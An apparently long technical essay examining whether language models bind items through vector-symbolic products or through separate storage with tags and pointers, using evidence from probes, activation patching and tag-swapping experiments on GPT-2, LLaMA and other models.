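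The swap must cover every head that retrieves the answer. It must also leave later positions unchanged. Feng and Steinhardt freeze these positions because the model would otherwise recompute them from the altered entries. They also exchange whole residual-stream activations between positions, but this separates the formats less well because each object's colour or tag moves with it.

Another of their edits is more useful. They average the difference between activations with the second tag and activations with the first over many texts, then add this difference to one object and subtract it from the other. If tags are simply added, the edit exchanges the tags whatever the objects are. If a model instead multiplied each object by its colour at the object's position, the difference for a coin would be

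$$(\text{blue} - \text{red}) \circledast \text{coin}$$

which depends on the coin. Averaged over many unrelated objects, it would be close to zero and the edit would do almost nothing. The same goes for $(M_{\text{blue}} - M_{\text{red}})\,\text{coin}$.

One can also copy activations from a run with a different object into the original run, one position and layer at a time. With product or matrix storage, replacing the vector at the full stop should change the answer in some range of layers where replacing the one at "coin" does not. With separate storage, the position where replacement changes the answer should move directly from "coin" to the final "the". Zhang and McCoy used this method at every token of prompts about occupations, including the full stop between the two sentences. They describe a shift from the subject in early layers to the final token in late ones, as expected with separate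 storage.

The prompt confounds colour with order, because the blue box is also the second box and the coin is the second object. According to *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), activations contain an index of the order in which items appear, and this index affects which items a model binds. A model could therefore answer correctly by pairing the second box with the second object. Introducing both boxes first and then listing their contents in reverse order separates colour from order. Half of the prompts should also ask about the red box, since otherwise a model could answer correctly by repeating the latest object.

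The errors for larger numbers of boxes follow from the capacity formulas. Suppose product storage can use 512 components of the residual stream, and there are 1,000 possible objects. The formula of Frady and colleagues then gives an error rate of 1% at about 14 boxes and about 50% at 50 boxes. Because cross-talk favours no particular object, only about 5% of the errors at 50 boxes should name the contents of another box, compared with nearly all errors in separate storage. (Language models tend to repeat words from the text for other reasons, which would raise the 5%.)

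If matrix storage uses slots, readability should drop once the number of boxes passes a threshold. A residual stream of 4,096 components has room for 32 perpendicular slots of 128 components each, so a 33rd box would have to share a slot. If the matrices are instead random and orthogonal and use the whole space, readability declines as gradually as with product storage. Matrix storage should also fail on a box labelled with a made-up word, however few boxes there are, because the word has no matrix.

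Separate storage can also fail. If its keys are based on order, it should confuse neighbouring boxes most. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle of the context, so a drop in accuracy there does not show that a sum is overloaded.

### Why a linear probe is not enough

The obvious test for product storage is to train a linear probe to read the object in the blue box from the vector at the full stop. If it succeeds, has one found a product? It hasn't, because convolution with one fixed role is multiplication by a fixed matrix. For the role (0, 1, 0, 0) from the four-component example, the matrix is

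$$C_{\text{blue}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which moves every component down by one place. A linear probe can include the inverse of this matrix in its weights, just as it can include the inverse of $M_{\text{blue}}$. The two formats are indistinguishable as long as the role stays the same.

Zhang and McCoy show the same for tensor products. They build a probe for "subject" by undoing the linear map that follows the tensor product, unbinding with the subject role and comparing the result with every filler vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single weight matrix. Probes built this way mostly matched trained ones. We should therefore expect linear probes to succeed if hidden states contain products, but we should also expect them to succeed without products.

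The situation changes when the roles vary. Let "coin" be (1, 2, 0, −1) and "key" be (2, −1, 1, 0), and suppose each of four boxes holds a coin or a key. The boxes' roles shift the components by one place (blue), two (red), three (green) or none (white). Each bound vector holds a single pair of box and object. The table gives the scores of two linear probes that should respond to coins. The first probe's weights, (−1, 1, 2, 0), suit blue boxes, and the second's, (−1, 0, 1, 1), suit blue and red boxes.

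| Box | First probe, coin | First probe, "key" | Second probe, coin | Second probe, "key" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Red | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Green | −4 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| White | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The first probe fails on red boxes. No linear probe can work for all four colours, because the four shifted versions of the coin add up to (2, 2, 2, 2), and so do those of the "key". Any linear probe therefore gives both objects the same average score across the four colours.

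The second probe shows that a linear probe can also succeed where the algebra predicts failure. It is perfectly accurate on two roles without receiving the role as input, because four bound vectors in four dimensions can be linearly independent. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, while five colours and 20 objects give only 100 combinations, so a linear probe can learn each combination separately. The probe can fail as the algebra predicts only if the test includes colours that were absent from its training.

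Nonlinear probes have a different problem, which is that they can read the object without being given the role. Take the alternating sum of a bound vector's components (first minus second plus third minus fourth) and square it. In every box, the result is 0 for a coin and 16 for a "key", because shifting the components can only change the sign of the sum. This quadratic probe wouldn't work in FHRR, where all the magnitudes are one and a random role hides the filler completely.

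Dawlah and colleagues include a quadratic probe in their tests because a linear one can't form the products needed to read a role from a tensor product. When a tensor product memory $M$ holds several pairs with perpendicular roles of length one, however, the natural quadratic readout is

$$M M^\top = \text{key}\,\text{key}^\top + \text{coin}\,\text{coin}^\top$$

This reveals which objects are present but not which box holds which. To get the pairing, the probe still needs the role.

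### Tests that separate products from matrices

A probe that takes the role as an input computes a score for each candidate object $f$ from the role $r$ and the stored vector $s$:

$$\text{score}(f) = \sum_{i,j,k} B_{ijk}\, f_i\, r_j\, s_k$$

The weights $B$ are the same for all colours. Unbinding by circular correlation has this form, and in the example above it would give "coins" a score of 6 and "keys" a score of 0 in every box. Dhayalkar's recoverability measure also cues the probe with a role. Training the probe on some colours and testing it on others is the decisive step. The probe should succeed on the new colours if the model stores products, but fail if each colour has its own unrelated matrix, because $M_{\text{red}}$ and $M_{\text{blue}}$ would not determine $M_{\text{green}}$. With 512-component vectors, $B$ has 134 million weights, so one would have to compress the vectors first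 or restrict $B$ to a particular kind of binding.

Some bilinear probes can't show that a model stores a bound product. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) fits one matrix $M_r$ per relation and uses it to score a pair of hidden states, one from the subject's name and one from the object's. In the boxes example, the score would be $x_{\text{blue}}^\top M_{\text{holds}}\, x_{\text{coin}}$. An attention head compares a query with a key in the same way, because $q \cdot k$ can also be written as two hidden states with a matrix between them. A high score would therefore fit separate storage at least as well as a stored product.

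Tensor-product decomposition, which Zhang and McCoy used to reconstruct hidden states, has to account for everything in a vector, whereas a probe only has to find one item in it. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) introduced the method for recurrent networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, extend it to large language models. They note that all major VSAs are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear map, so a good fit doesn't show which one a network uses. They also don't claim that the network computes a tensor product.

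Their most demanding test withholds some combinations of role and filler from the fit. If a network stored each combination as an unrelated vector, the reconstruction could match the withheld fillers to their roles only by chance, with probability $1/n!$ for $n$ withheld pairs, or one in six for three. Beating this baseline rules out a separate code for every pair but not matrix storage, because a matrix for "blue" fitted to keys, rings and pens will also work for coins. Distinguishing matrix storage from holographic binding requires withholding the role altogether and deriving its map from the vector for the colour word.

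The fitted maps offer a further test. For each colour $r$, let $A_r$ be the matrix that turns an object's vector into its contribution to the stored sum. If the model uses convolution, the matrices $C_r$ are circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted by one place. Circulant matrices commute. But the model may use different coordinates for objects and for the stored sum, in which case one finds $A_r = W C_r V$ with unknown matrices $W$ and $V$, and neither property is visible. Comparing colours removes $V$:

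$$A_{\text{red}} A_{\text{blue}}^{-1} = W\, C_{\text{red}} C_{\text{blue}}^{-1}\, W^{-1}$$

These ratios commute with each other if the binding is a convolution or a componentwise product, while ratios of arbitrary matrices generally don't. The test needs at least three colours, because two give only one ratio. Unlike circulant structure in the matrices, commutation of the ratios doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

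The ratios would commute even if the model only added a tag to each object, because all the $A_r$ would then be equal and every ratio would be the identity matrix. If the ratios don't commute, the model may still multiply roles by fillers as GHRR does, where order matters. If the model stores objects in separate slots, the ratios don't exist in this form, since each $A_r$ writes to a different subspace.

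The remaining test reverses the lookup, which HRR allows with the same operation:

$$\text{coin}^* \circledast s \approx \text{blue} + \text{cross-talk}$$

A probe fitted to retrieve objects from colours should therefore also retrieve colours from objects without further training, provided both are expressed in matching coordinates. With matrix storage, the role is a matrix, so there is no role vector to retrieve. One can still identify the role by applying each known role matrix to the coin's vector and comparing the result with $s$, but this works only for known roles. Asking the model which box holds the coin is a poor substitute for the probe, because with separate storage another head could perform the reverse lookup.

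Separate storage is easier to test when one word takes part in two relations, as "food" does when Alice prepares the food that Bob eats. Adding separate tags for both people and both verbs to "food" would not preserve who did what, whereas adding two products would. *Slot Machines* (2026), which studies such cases, points out that a model could avoid the problem by storing one of the relations at the next token. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model stored products unless one has also checked the neighbouring positions.

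### What a head should write at the query position

When a softmax head finds the coin, the key affects only the weight. If nearly all the weight falls on the position of "coin", the head adds

$$W_O W_V\, x_{\text{coin}} = W_O W_V\, \text{coin} + W_O W_V T\, \text{blue}$$

to the residual stream at the final "the". If the value matrix keeps the object and discards the copied colour, the last term is zero. The coin then arrives already separated from its key, and a linear probe can read it without being given "blue". The residual stream at "the" does contain "blue", because the model needed it to form the query, but the two vectors are merely added. This is what Dhayalkar's reading predicts for the output of an unbinding step. It is also what a plain lookup table predicts, so finding an unbound coin there can't decide between them.

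A product at this position would be more surprising. If a probe could read the coin from the head's output only when given "blue", then either the head copied a bound pair from elsewhere or a later step bound the coin again.

In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) treat the output matrix as such a rebinding step. A probe trained on the vector for "coin" at its own position would then fail at "the", because $W_O W_V$ has moved the information about the coin to other directions. Finding it there needs no new training. Knittel and colleagues note that multiplying a matrix of nearly perpendicular vectors by its transpose gives a nearly diagonal matrix, so the transpose of $W_O$ roughly undoes the step.

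But the new label belongs to the head, not to the box. If we swap the contents of the two boxes and ask about the red box, a standard head that discards the copied colour should write almost the same vector as before, as in the cup and hat example. A TP-Transformer head could write a different vector.

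## What measurements of trained transformers show

Knittel and colleagues looked for VSA operations in the weights of GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 components. Most of their measurements concern its feed-forward networks, which have 3,072 neurons each. A neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input weights and, if the result is large enough, adds its output vector to the stream. The input weights have as many components as a word embedding (the vector with which a token enters the model), so one can measure which embeddings they resemble.

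### Near-orthogonal weights

Binding by a matrix works only if the matrix roughly preserves lengths and angles. To test for this property in GPT-2, Knittel and colleagues multiplied the model's word embeddings, attention matrices and neuron output vectors by their own transposes. Each off-diagonal entry of such a product is the dot product of two different vectors. The published plots show large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere.

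A matrix of random numbers would produce much the same plots. Two random unit vectors with 768 components have a typical cosine of 0.036, and GPT-2's weights were random before training. The plots therefore show that training preserved a property that VSA operations need, but they don't show that GPT-2 performs these operations.

### Neurons as sums of words

If neurons detect bundles of words, their input weights should resemble sums of word embeddings. To test this, Knittel and colleagues listed the most similar neurons for each word. They then went through each neuron's candidate words in order of similarity, adding a word's embedding to the sum whenever this raised the sum's cosine similarity to the neuron's weights. In the first layer, the final cosine was at least 0.5 for more than 80% of neurons and at least 0.3 for more than 95%.

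For later layers, the sums could also include the output vectors of earlier attention heads and neurons. In the middle layers, 30 to 50% of the neurons reached a cosine of 0.3. Most of the sums contained up to 40 vectors.

These figures need a comparison with chance, which neither the paper nor its appendices provide, but one can calculate it for random vectors. Take 50,257 random unit vectors, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, and a random target in 768 dimensions. The dot products with the target have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. The best 40 lie on average 3.45 standard deviations above zero, so their mean dot product $\mu$ is 0.124. Apart from this shared component, they are unrelated to each other. The cosine between the target and the sum of the best $K$ vectors is then about

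$$\frac{K\mu}{\sqrt{K^2\mu^2 + K(1-\mu^2)}}$$

which is 0.62 for $K = 40$. The same calculation for other numbers of vectors gives

| Random vectors in the sum | Cosine with a random target |
| --- | --- |
| best 5 | 0.30 |
| best 20 | 0.50 |
| best 40 | 0.62 |
| best 140 | 0.80 |

A neuron with random weights would therefore pass the 0.5 mark with 20 words and the 0.3 mark with five.

Knittel and colleagues excluded weak matches by discarding every vector whose cosine with the neuron's weights was below 0.05, and those below 0.1 unless they raised the total by more than 0.04. These rules would not lower the chance level, because about 140 of the 50,257 random vectors have a cosine above 0.1. Starting from lists of neurons for each word limits the number of candidates, but even if each word listed only two or three neurons, a neuron would still have about 40 candidates on average, enough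 for a cosine of 0.62.

Real embeddings could shift the chance level in either direction. Related words have similar embeddings, so the errors of the chosen words partly add up instead of cancelling. If the parts of the 40 vectors that are unrelated to the target had an average cosine of 0.1 with each other, the chance level would fall from 0.62 to 0.34. If the embeddings and the neuron's weights both lay within the same 300 dimensions, the chance level would rise to 0.79. In the middle layers, the real level seems to have been lower than for random vectors, since at least half of the neurons there did not reach 0.3. A proper control would be to run the same search on artificial neurons whose weights have the same overall statistics as the real ones.

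Some matches are far closer than chance would produce. The weights of neuron 2537 in layer 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.91 with a combination of two vectors, the reversed outputs of two neurons in layer 0. The best two random vectors would reach only about 0.2. Another neuron in layer 1 reaches 0.72 with three attention output vectors, compared with about 0.25 by chance.

The word lists are also suggestive. The words for one first-layer neuron are mostly male first names, such as "Chris", "Kevin" and "Jeff", and the website Neuronpedia also describes it as responding to people's first names. Another neuron's list begins with "remarked", "commented", "complained" and "said". Coherence alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random direction that lies near "remarked" will probably lie near "said" too.

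Knittel and colleagues sometimes read too much into a small cosine. One neuron responds to "CNN", "NBC" and "TRUMP". They could not find what it passes on to later neurons, but noticed that its output had a cosine of 0.07 with the token "Greenwald". They suggest that GPT-2 may have overfitted to news about the journalist Glenn Greenwald and the US election. But about 1,300 of 50,257 random vectors would have a cosine of at least 0.07 with any given vector.

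### The ablation of one neuron

The study's only intervention was on neuron 1321 in layer 7. The neuron's weights suggest that it combines the outputs of two first-layer neurons, each responding to a set of words, and raises the probability of "to" after words such as "bring" and "relating". When Knittel and colleagues set its output to zero, the score of "to" as the next token fell for the prompt "In relation" but not for "I was listening", although "to" fits well after both.

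This is the expected result if the neuron responds to particular words rather than promoting "to" everywhere. But the test used only two prompts, and Knittel and colleagues report the direction of the change but not its size. The circuit also detects membership in a set, for which superposition is enough, and involves no pair that the text defines.

The same is true of most of their evidence. A sum of first names has no roles, and none of the tests measure whether GPT-2 can recover a filler from a role. The matches between later neurons and earlier output vectors do support the idea that layers pass information by writing to and reading from nearly perpendicular directions. One can call each write a binding by a fixed matrix, but that label adds no predictions about the weights.

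### Decoding activations into a VSA

Instead of comparing a model's weights with VSA operations, one can train a separate network to translate its activations into VSA vectors. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, using analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso". They gave each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 components, all either 1 or −1. For the example, the target vector is

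$$y = \operatorname{sign}(\text{Denmark} \odot \text{krone} + \text{Mexico} \odot \text{peso})$$

Binding is elementwise multiplication, so each vector is its own inverse, and multiplying $y$ by "Mexico" gives a noisy version of "peso".

Bronzini and colleagues built the probe's input from the residual stream at the last token, just before the model would produce the last word. They took every layer in the second half of the model, grouped these layers into five clusters and summed the cluster averages. They then trained the probe, a neural network with 55 to 71 million parameters, to map this vector to $y$. After training, they multiplied the probe's output by the vectors for words from the analogy and compared the results with the list of concepts, accepting a match if the cosine exceeded 0.1.

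They trained the network on analogies written with colons and tested it on the form "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". The table compares, as percentages, how often the language model's top prediction was the right word, how often the word appeared when they applied the model's output matrix directly to the activations (the logit lens), and how often the probe recovered it.

| Model | Model's top prediction | Logit lens | Probe |
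| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 26.7 | 30.0 | 69.2 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 36.9 | 41.3 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 35.2 | 46.7 | 89.1 |
| Phi-4 | 51.9 | 58.5 | 88.7 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 52.9 | 71.4 | 87.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1 | 77.3 | 86.6 |

The probe's accuracy averaged 83%. In two control tests with Llama 3.1, randomly permuting the activations reduced accuracy to 8%, and unbinding with concepts unrelated to the text reduced it to 10%. In 76% of all cases, the probe recovered the target together with its key, such as "peso" with "Mexico".

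The analogies were split at random into training and test sets. On the test set, the best encoder's output matched 94% of the components of $y$, with a cosine of 0.89. The proper baseline is a match of 75% and a cosine of 0.5, the scores of a null model that received permuted activations. The two products in $y$ disagree in half of their components, where their sum is zero. If the sign step turns these zeros into −1, three quarters of the components of $y$ are −1, and a constant vector of −1s would get the same scores as the null model.

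A larger problem is that the test in the new wording used the same word pairs as the training. Many training analogies paired "Mexico" with "peso", with other countries in place of Denmark. The network could learn to produce the product of "Mexico" and "peso" whenever the activations indicated Mexico and currencies, even if they contained no information about "peso". The control tests do not rule this out, because each either destroys the information about Mexico or requires a different answer.

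Llama 4 Scout usually predicted a space rather than a word, and in about half of the cases the target was not among its top five predictions. The probe still recovered the target and its key in 70% of these cases. Bronzini and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents answers it doesn't output. The logit lens result partly supports this interpretation, since the method requires no training on the word pairs and found the target in 77% of all cases. But some of the answers the probe recovered may come from its own training rather than from the model.

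Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge the risk but found few obvious signs of it. In about 2% of cases, the probe returned a word linked to the key in a different kind of analogy, such as Australia's capital instead of its language. The probe returned no concept for about 90% of the mathematical analogies in two of the models, so it does not produce an answer for every input. Withholding some pairs from training would be a more direct test.

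The experiment by Bronzini and colleagues shows that activations contain enough information to construct the VSA vector, but not that they have its structure. The researchers chose the random vectors without reference to the model, and they multiplied "Mexico" by "peso" themselves when they built the training target. A network with tens of millions of parameters can produce that product from activations that only contain the two words in separate directions. The same network could be trained to produce a circular convolution or a list instead. Even a perfect score on withheld pairs would therefore not show that language models use this VSA.

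The main probe also works in only one direction, so changing a VSA vector doesn't change the model's behaviour. In a preliminary trial of a two-way version, Bronzini and colleagues steered models from one language to another, with success rates between 20% and 96% depending on the languages. This trial used a single vector for each language and no binding. A separate question-answering experiment also added concepts together without binding them.

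### Exchanging tags in the residual stream

Interventions can show which activations a model uses. Feng and Steinhardt studied prompts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked where one of them lives. Most of their experiments used LLaMA-30B, an early model from Meta.

Replacing the activations at "France" with those at a country from another text, at every layer, while leaving all other positions unchanged, made the model answer as though Alice lived in the new country. Replacing the activations at "Alice" had the corresponding effect. The model therefore stores most of the information it needs about each item at that item's own position.

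Feng and Steinhardt also found that the model did not link Alice to France by their positions in the text. Because the model applies rotary embeddings anew at every layer, the researchers could give stored activations the rotation of a different position without changing their contents. Swapping the apparent positions of Alice and Bob barely changed the answers. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, which looked like a general bias toward later items.

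The decisive experiment was the edit that exchanges tags by adding and subtracting an averaged difference, which Feng and Steinhardt estimated from 500 samples. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer, in percent:

| Question about | No edit | Countries edited | People edited | Both edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | 99 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Second person | 100 | 3 | 1 | 99 |

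Editing only the countries or only the people made the model pair Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Editing both restored the original pairing. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

Feng and Steinhardt's edit to the countries would have changed little if the model had multiplied each country by a representation of its resident. The results also count against the model storing the finished pairs at the full stop. That position kept its original activations during the edit, so a model that read the pairs from there would have given the original answers. The evidence favours the view that the model stores countries and residents separately and adds a tag to each.

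Tags measured in one task can work in another. In prompts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt erased the original tags, which reduced accuracy to chance (33%), then inserted tag differences measured in other tasks. Accuracy rose to 80% with tags from a task about favourite foods and 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes, compared with 88% for the task's own tags. It reached only 47% with tags from a task with biographies, where each attribute is typically a whole sentence. Linear combinations of tags also usually worked, provided that the two tags were far enough apart. With two nearly identical tags, the model was right about half of the time, as expected from a lookup with nearly identical keys.

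Multiple-choice questions with the options listed before the question were an exception. In a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions, replacing the activations at the end of the word "Negative" and at the following whitespace with those from another text almost completely changed which letter the model associated with that option. The replaced tokens were the same in both texts, so their activations had to contain both the option and its letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this "direct binding". It needn't involve multiplication, because a head could have copied the letter to the option's position, as the first head in the cup and hat example copies the object to the colour.

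These experiments changed all layers at a given position at once, so they show where in the text the model stores its tags but not which layer reads them. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* located the order index behind these tags in a small subspace of the activations but did not identify the attention heads that use it.

### From tags to pointers

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), by Prakash and colleagues, describes the retrieval step as a "lookback". A token in the text holds an address along with information about the bound items, and a later token holds a pointer to that address. An attention head matches the pointer with the address and retrieves the information. The pointer acts as a query, the address as a key and the information as a value, which is consistent with separate storage. The evidence for retrieval by position came from short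 texts with two or three groups of items, where the correct answer was always the last item in its group.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger extended the tests to 20 groups, using nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They replaced the entire residual stream at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, with the residual stream from another prompt.

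Suppose the original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The other prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" After the replacement, the answer reveals what kind of cue the last token was carrying:

- "jam" means that it carried the position of the second group
- "ale" means that it carried the name "Ann"
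- "pie" means that it carried a pointer to the word "pie" itself

The original answer, "tea", would mean that the replacement had no effect.

In the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, all three kinds of cues accumulated at the last token in layers 16 to 18. Position alone determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. When the model did not choose the group indicated by the position cue, it tended to choose a neighbouring one.

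Confusion between neighbours fits separate storage with order-based keys better than it fits VSA cross-talk.

Another test distinguished a pointer from the object it points to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original prompt. When they copied the last token's activations into the original run just before retrieval, the model didn't answer "cod", but it did when they copied them one layer later. The last token therefore carries only a pointer until a particular layer and the object from then on. If it had collected a sum of bound pairs at an earlier layer, that sum would have included "cod", and the model could have unbound it after the transfer. If the model does use such a sum, it must copy and unbind it within one layer.

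### The direction of the lookup

The type of cue also depends on which item the question asks for. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a formula that predicts the model's answers after an intervention by combining the position, the name and the pointer. They then removed one part at a time. The table gives the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities for groups of three items, where 1 is a perfect match:

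| Cues in the formula | Asked for the first item | Asked for the middle item | Asked for the last item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the name | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The second row from the bottom covers what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the lexical mechanism, which uses whichever item appears in the question, whether or not it is a person's name. Removing it has little effect when the answer is the first item in a group but a large effect when the answer is the last. The pattern is reversed for the pointer.

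They attribute this to the direction of attention, which runs only from later tokens to earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the model can copy "Tim" to the position of "tea" and later use the name to find the drink, but it can't copy "tea" back to the position of "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?", it must get a pointer to "Tim" and then follow it to the name.

A bound pair in HRR would not need this detour, because either member can be used to retrieve the other. If the model stored a product of the two at the later word, it could answer both questions with one retrieval mechanism. The asymmetry is therefore evidence against reversible binding in these tasks, though the model could still be storing products and reading them in only one direction.

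When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, the formula at first continued to work well. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the name cue had weakened, and the position cue had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long text.

### Later work on relations and changing states

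The simple prompts contain no facts that change. If someone moves the coin from the blue box to the red one, a model that stores bound pairs in a running sum should subtract the old pair and add the new one, as the delta rule does. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) instead finds that models gather the relevant parts of the text when they need the state of a particular box, without tracking every box along the way. This also favours separate storage, since a model can keep all the earlier statements in its cache and work out the box's state after reading the question.

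Texts with several relations are closer to the cases that are difficult for simple tags. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) identifies a subspace of the activations that carries information about such relations. Its overall structure survives shuffling and ablation, but its location changes between contexts. Correcting for this change by adding a vector improved the fit. This result fits additive tags better than multiplication by a role, which would generally do more than shift the activations, but the evidence is indirect.

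The same study applies its subspace to propositional probing, which Feng, Russell and Steinhardt proposed in 2024 as a way to monitor what a model represents as true about the situation in a text, including who has which property. In one example, the text describes a CEO living in Canada and later mentions that the person living in Canada is female. The probe has to combine these two statements to link "CEO" with "female", even though the stereotype suggests "male". The subspace appears to contain the necessary information. Finding it there doesn't show whether the model forms a product, because a shared tag could also connect the statements.

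### Tests of convolution

None of these experiments tests for circular convolution. Knittel and colleagues interpret fixed matrices as binding, Bronzini and colleagues use elementwise multiplication, and the results on tags and pointers don't require multiplicative binding. None of the experiments applies Dhayalkar's three proposed measures either, although parts of them come close.

The Hyperdimensional Probe resembles his test of recoverability because it unbinds with a role to find a filler, but the bound pair comes from the researchers' training target. The experiments with 20 groups vary the number of pairs, as his interference test would. The errors among neighbouring groups suggest confusion between keys rather than cross-talk in a sum. A comparable curve for a VSA memory would also require varying how similar the items are.

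The near-diagonal plots of GPT-2's matrices only partly address his remaining measure, alignment with VSA operators. They show how close the matrices are to orthogonal, but convolutions with unitary roles are only one kind of orthogonal matrix. A single head in GPT-2 small couldn't match such a convolution, because its combined matrix $W_V W_O$ has a rank of at most 64, while convolution with a unitary role preserves all 768 dimensions. The best possible fit would account for only one twelfth of the sum of the convolution matrix's squared entries. Twelve heads that attended to the same position could together supply the full rank, so a fit to their summed matrices would be a fairer test.
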